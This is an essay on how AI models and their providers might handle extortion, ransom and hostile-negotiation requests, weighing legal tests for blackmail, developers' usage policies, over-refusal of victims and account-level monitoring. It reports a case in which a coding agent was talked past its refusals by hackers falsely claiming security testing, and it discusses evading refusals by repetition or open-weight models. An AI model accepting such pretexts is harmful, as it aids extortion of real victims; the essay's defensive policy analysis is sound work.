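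A separate extortion evaluation for every new model seems hard to justify, but leaving extortion out altogether is also a mistake. Developers could add a threat scenario to the manipulation and negotiation tests they already run. They could use a simulated opponent with fixed rules and score the average gain over all negotiations, including refusals. If a new model took, say, ten points more of the range than its predecessor, the developer would have good reason to pay for the trial with people.

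## Which requests for negotiation help a model should refuse

A model asked how to respond to an opening figure that is far too high can sensibly advise making a low counteroffer, giving a reason for it and conceding in shrinking steps. That advice would help a firm facing a ransom demand, a kidnapped man's family, a tenant who wants her deposit back or a union in a pay dispute, but it would also help the extorter. A model can't give it to only some of these people unless it knows who is asking and what the other side stands to lose.

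Refusing to give general negotiation advice would achieve little, since any textbook on negotiation contains it. A refusal matters more when the help is specific, such as reading a particular company's files, deciding how much ransom to demand from it, or negotiating with hundreds of victims.

### The puzzle of blackmail

Suppose a man learns that a married executive is having an affair. In most places he may lawfully tell her husband, and he may lawfully ask her for $5,000. But if he offers to keep quiet for the $5,000, he commits blackmail. The legal scholar Glanville Williams drew attention to this oddity in 1954, and scholars still disagree about why combining these two lawful acts is a crime.

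James Lindgren proposed in 1984 that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to somebody else. A blackmailer who threatens to tell a husband about his wife's affair uses the husband's interest in knowing for his own profit, while a tenant who threatens to sue over her deposit uses only her own claim. This account explains the affair example well, but it works less well for a former lover who threatens to publish his own memoir. In 1988, Ronald Coase instead stressed the effort blackmailers waste uncovering secrets in order to be paid to keep them. A few libertarians, including Walter Block, conclude that blackmail should be legal.

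English law offers a more practical test. Under the Theft Act 1968, someone who makes a demand with menaces, in order to gain money or property or to cause its loss, commits blackmail unless they believe both that they have reasonable grounds for the demand and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. Other countries draw the line differently, but a model could usefully apply much the same test to a request, based on whether the user has a reasonable claim to the money and whether the threat is a proper way to press it.

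A model may not be able to answer either question from the text of a request alone. A tenant who writes "Pay by Friday or we will see you in court" is making a threat, but usually a lawful one. A polite note that mentions a hotel, a husband and a financial difficulty may be blackmail. A filter that looked for threatening language would block the tenant's message and miss the blackmail.

### Six requests

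The easiest request to judge is a firm's request for help replying to a ransom demand. The firm threatens nobody and wants to lose less of its own money, so a model should help, even if the messages the firm pastes in are full of threats. Jackson reports that the ransomware group BlackBasta has offered discounts for quick payment but has also taken ransoms without providing a working key. Criminals working with another group, Medusa, have claimed that a negotiator stole the first payment and that the victim must pay again. Besides helping with wording, a model could warn a manager about both risks before she rushes to pay for a discount.

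A model should refuse to price files that the user has stolen, because the user has no claim to the money and no right to publish. But the victim needs a similar calculation. To set its limit, the firm in the example has to estimate what publication would cost it, and an extorter could use that estimate. The firm's finance department already knows what it can afford, though, so a user who asks a model to work out from bank statements the most a company could pay is much more likely to be an extorter. The same is true of a user who uploads the records of several unrelated companies.

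A letter that threatens a lawsuit is normally fine if the user has a plausible claim. A tenant whose landlord has kept a $2,000 deposit can demand it back and say that she will sue. She may be able to ask for more, since some US states let tenants recover two or three times a deposit that a landlord wrongly withholds. It would be different if she demanded $10,000 and threatened to tell the tax authorities about the landlord's undeclared rent, because the tax debt has nothing to do with her deposit. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a lawyer's demand letter was extortion as a matter of law. The lawyer had threatened to publicly accuse the dancer Michael Flatley of rape, and to report other alleged offences, unless he paid a large settlement. A model that helps with demand letters therefore has to check what the letter threatens as well as whether there is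 a dispute.

Threatening to expose an affair unless the other person pays is blackmail, and a model should refuse to help with it. But a friend who doesn't want money might also want to write to the husband, "Tell her by Sunday or I will." English blackmail law would not normally cover that, because the friend seeks no gain or loss in money or property, though some other legal systems have wider coercion offences. A model could reasonably help the friend think about whether to send the message. If the wife wanted to threaten to tell her husband's employer about the affair unless he gave her the house, the model should decline to write the threat and help her with the divorce settlement instead.

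Police and response companies have good reasons to want a convincing extorter for training simulations. Whether a model should help depends mainly on whether somebody could send the output to a real victim. If the model plays an extorter against an invented company, one turn at a time, and then explains how the trainee did, it produces little that a criminal could use. But a finished set of messages that names a real company and its real directors could be sent to them, so the model should refuse to write it even if the user calls it a simulation.

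Finally, suppose a user gives an autonomous agent a list of people and tells it to collect money from them. They might be customers with unpaid bills or people whose private photographs the user has stolen. Before contacting anyone, the agent would need to know what each person owes and why. Even with a lawful list, if 2% of 10,000 entries are wrong, the agent will pursue 200 people for money they do not owe. US law requires debt collectors to stop collecting and verify a debt if the person disputes it in writing within 30 days, and forbids them from threatening action they can't legally take or don't intend to take. An agent told only to collect as much as possible could easily break both rules. Its provider should at least require a record of each debt, a way for people to dispute it and a person who handles the disputes.

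### What developers' rules cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans generating content for extortion. It also bans intimidation, threats to share intimate images, misuse of confidential data and abusive debt collection. It does not ban hard bargaining or lawful threats as such. A service that uses Claude to prepare legal documents for individuals to sign or file must have a qualified person review them and must tell clients that it used AI. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

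Anthropic forbids using its models to convince people that they are dealing with a human when they are not, even when those people are criminals. So the victim firm's delegate could not pose as an employee while answering the extorter overnight. Disclosing that it is an AI might cost the firm money, judging by Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, in which people offered worse terms to players labelled as AI. A model that only drafts messages avoids the problem because a person sends them.

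Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the more general guidance that Claude should help the people it works for and society, without doing anything unsafe, unethical or deceptive. This may affect how Claude bargains as well as whom it helps. If the firm would pay $300,000, a delegate that tells the extorter $100,000 is the absolute maximum is lying. It could instead offer $60,000 and decline to discuss its limit. That may also be the better tactic, since Liu found that delegates sometimes revealed a limit while trying to sound tough.

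Under the constitution, clear malicious intent is also a reason for Claude to be more cautious with related tasks it would otherwise help with, a point that the forum post *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* repeats. So once a user has said that the files are stolen, even an ordinary question about counteroffers should make Claude wary. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* explains why the company relies on judgement here. Fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but they can work badly in unanticipated situations, so Anthropic reserves absolute prohibitions for some especially high-stakes behaviour.

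OpenAI relies more on ranked rules. It reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the most basic prohibitions unchanged. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), these concern harms such as terrorism, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction, and the list does not mention extortion. The "root" rules, which no developer or user can override, are more relevant. According to Mowshowitz, the new version puts more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private personal information or breaking the law. These two concerns cover most extortion.

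Another rule, on harmful side effects, seems relevant but would help less. A Japanese comparison of the two versions, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), explains that a model needs explicit and specific permission before doing work that has unusually harmful side effects on other people. OpenAI has moved this rule from the root level to one that users can override. But an extorter intends the victim to be afraid, so the harm isn't a side effect, and the extorter would readily give permission anyway. The victim's protection has to come from the rule against breaking the law, which requires the model to recognise blackmail.

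Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that models should consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of the people affected. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. A model should therefore help either side in an ordinary dispute, such as one between a landlord and a tenant. OpenAI's separate usage policies, as revised in October 2025, banned threats, intimidation, harassment and illicit activities in general.

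### Refusing by subject, by side or by role

A model should not refuse all hostile negotiation, although that would be the simplest policy, because it would deny help to many people with lawful disputes while inconveniencing only a few criminals. A model can generally recognise hostile negotiation, but refusing to help with it would probably hurt victims at least as much as extorters. An established ransomware group has its own negotiators and playbook and can run another model on its own computers. A small business with 72 hours to respond may have nobody else to ask, especially when response companies are turning clients away. The policy would also exclude strikes, divorces and most litigation. A large company in a lawsuit can get help elsewhere, but a tenant often can't.

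Under a second policy, the model would help only the side under threat. This works for ransomware, but in a pay dispute the union threatens to strike, so the model would help the employer and refuse the workers. It would also help the landlord who kept the deposit, because the tenant is the one making a threat. The policy makes sense only if it is limited to wrongful threats, and to identify those, the model has to answer the same questions about claims and proper means as before.

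With that correction, the policy limits what an extorter can gain by pretending to be a victim. He will get advice written for victims, such as how to ask for proof, delay payment and find out whether a claim is a bluff. This might help him anticipate the victim's arguments, but it won't give him threats to send. The pretence works better when both sides need the same answer, such as an estimate of the damage publication would do.

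A third policy would allow models to advise but not to bargain by themselves. It mainly assumes that delegates are more dangerous because they let people haggle with many victims with little effort. It also assumes that a person who has to read every message may hesitate to send a cruel one. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated more when they could set a vague goal for a machine, which gives the second assumption some support.

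The first premise is weaker than it looks. In the earlier small-business example, haggling cost the extorter $20 per victim with a model and $1,500 with a person. If the provider blocks delegates, the extorter can still have a model write every message and copy it across by hand. If each negotiation takes 50 messages and each message takes two minutes to copy, this adds 100 minutes of work, or $50 at $30 an hour. Haggling then costs $70 per victim and still brings in an extra $710. The smallest fixed price worth haggling over rises from about $140 to about $490, so the policy might protect some very small victims. But most of the recorded criminal cases involve advice and drafting, which the policy would still allow. It would also stop a victim from using a delegate to answer messages through the night.

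### Answering widely and watching accounts

The remaining policy is to answer most requests and look for abuse across a whole account. One ransom conversation may be ambiguous, but a user who discusses stolen files from 17 organisations is easier to identify as an extorter. The policy works only if the provider can see enough of the account's activity, can tell extorters from other users, and acts before the extorters have done most of the harm.

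In response to the data extortion campaign it reported in August 2025, Anthropic banned the accounts, shared information with the authorities, built an automated screening tool and introduced a faster way to detect similar cases, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*. None of that would have happened if the criminal had used a model on his own computer. But by then he had targeted at least 17 organisations, including emergency services. Anthropic also added a section on malicious attacks on computers and networks to its usage policy, which took effect that September, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025). A clearer rule makes a ban easier to justify, but Anthropic still has to find the criminal.

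Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025 for violations of all kinds. Extorters are presumably a tiny fraction of them, and rare offenders are hard to identify accurately. Suppose a million accounts ask for help with hostile negotiations and 1,000 of them belong to extorters. A detector that catches 90% of extorters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 extorters and 9,990 innocent users, or about 11 innocent users for each extorter. A provider could use such a detector to choose accounts for review, but not to suspend them automatically.

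Professional ransom negotiators would be among the innocent users most likely to be flagged, because they also discuss stolen files and ransoms with one victim after another. Anthropic already lets security researchers and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar programme for incident response companies, insurers and police negotiators would reduce the number of wrongful flags. Users in the programme should still be monitored, because the DigitalMint negotiator who secretly worked with BlackCat would have passed a check of his job title.

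Whether a provider should keep answering extorters so that it can monitor them depends largely on whether catching them ends their campaigns, through arrests or otherwise. Suppose 100 extorters would each use a model against 50 firms. If the provider refuses them all, perhaps 30 give up on models and 70 switch to an open-weight model, which no provider monitors, and use it against 3,500 firms. If the provider instead answers them all and catches half after ten victims each, the total is 3,000 firms, provided that those it catches stop for good. If 70% of those caught switch to an open-weight model and carry on, the total is 4,400, which is more than if the provider had refused them all.

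Criminals can use open-weight models instead of commercial ones, and groups such as TITAN and The Gentlemen have already shown interest in having their own. But running a capable model takes equipment and some skill, and inexperienced extorters may not bother. Refusals by commercial providers therefore probably do more to stop beginners than to stop established groups.

A sensible provider would combine parts of each of these policies. Its models would answer general questions about bargaining and help people who appear to be victims. They would refuse once a request made clear that the user was pressing a wrongful threat, and would stay cautious for the rest of the conversation. Agents would need evidence of the debts before contacting many people to demand money. The provider would look for extortionists across conversations, because neither the wording of a single message nor the user's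 account of it is reliable enough to identify them.

### False claims and wrongly refused victims

Some criminals have already gotten help from a model by lying about their purpose. Members of the Aur0ra ransomware group repeatedly told Cursor, an AI coding agent, that they were doing legitimate security tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026). The agent refused some requests, but the hackers persisted. In one chat it reasoned that the work was legal because it was in a test environment. A threat intelligence director at Gambit Security, which found the logs, estimated that the agent made the hackers 30 to 50% faster.

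These chats concerned break-ins, but an extorter could lie about a negotiation just as easily. The new Model Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if someone describes the task as a simulation, unless they have explicit instructions otherwise. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an attack matter at least as much. In a negotiation, a provider could check some claims against what the agent can see. For example, a live conversation with a real company's staff is poor evidence that the negotiation is a training exercise.

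A model can also refuse people it should help. A manager who pastes in a ransom note, mentions stolen medical records and asks how much to offer uses most of the words an extorter would. If the model refuses, she may lose time she needs, or reply on her own while frightened.

To judge this trade-off, a provider needs to know how often each model refuses extorters and how often it refuses harmless requests that look similar. Published refusal rates are a weak guide because they mostly concern crime in general. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, has the right kind of design, with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts, but it does not focus on extortion. A version for negotiation could pair a victim's question about a counteroffer with an extorter's, or a lawful demand letter with one that threatens exposure.

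Suppose one model refuses 95% of extorters and 30% of victims, while another refuses 85% of extorters and 2% of victims. If 100 extorters and 10,000 victims ask for help, the stricter model refuses ten more extorters but also 2,800 more victims. If each of those ten extorters would attack 50 firms, the stricter model keeps 500 firms from facing an extorter with AI help. The more permissive model looks better on these numbers, but that could change if each extorter attacked many more firms or if the model helped extorters far more than victims.

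A refusal rate for single requests also overstates how much protection refusals provide, because a determined criminal will ask again after a refusal that may discourage a victim from doing so. If a model refuses 80% of an extortionist's requests and each attempt is independent, the extortionist has about a 67% chance of getting at least one answer in five attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated requests is another reason to track refusals across an account.

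A refusal can be partial. OpenAI's 2025 Spec mentioned "safe completion", in which a model gives the harmless part of an answer. If a model can't tell whether a user is an extorter or a victim, it could still explain what a test decryption proves, suggest contacting the police and ask whose files they are, all of which a victim can use.

### When paying may be illegal

A model that helps a victim negotiate a ransom may be helping to arrange an illegal payment. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. In a 2021 advisory, it warned that victims can violate sanctions by paying a ransom to anyone on the list, and so can companies that help them pay, including insurers and incident response firms. A victim can face a civil penalty even if it did not know who would receive the money. It can apply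 for a licence to pay, but OFAC refuses by default. If OFAC later considers a penalty, it counts a prompt and complete report to law enforcement strongly in the victim's favour.

The victim often can't be sure whom it would be paying. In May 2024, the US, the UK and Australia imposed sanctions on Dmitry Khoroshev, whom they identified as LockBit's leader. But ransomware groups change their names, and criminals under sanctions have used other groups' software, so checking the name on the ransom note against a sanctions list is not enough. A model could compare the note, the payment address and the attackers' methods with public reports and alert the firm if they suggest someone under sanctions, but a lawyer should make the final judgement.

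These rules restrict payments and other dealings, so they do not give a model a good reason to stop talking to victims. It can usually help a firm ask for proof, gain time and estimate its losses while lawyers check whether the firm may pay. The model should refuse to help disguise the recipient or send money in a way that avoids a bank's checks. A delegate should not accept any price until the lawyers have finished.

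Families of hostages can face a similar problem if the kidnappers belong to a terrorist organisation, since American law forbids giving such groups material support. The US Justice Department said in 2015 that it had never used that law to prosecute a hostage's family or friends for paying a ransom. A model would do better to explain both the law and the department's statement, and to help the family reach the government's hostage specialists, than to tell them only that payment is a crime.
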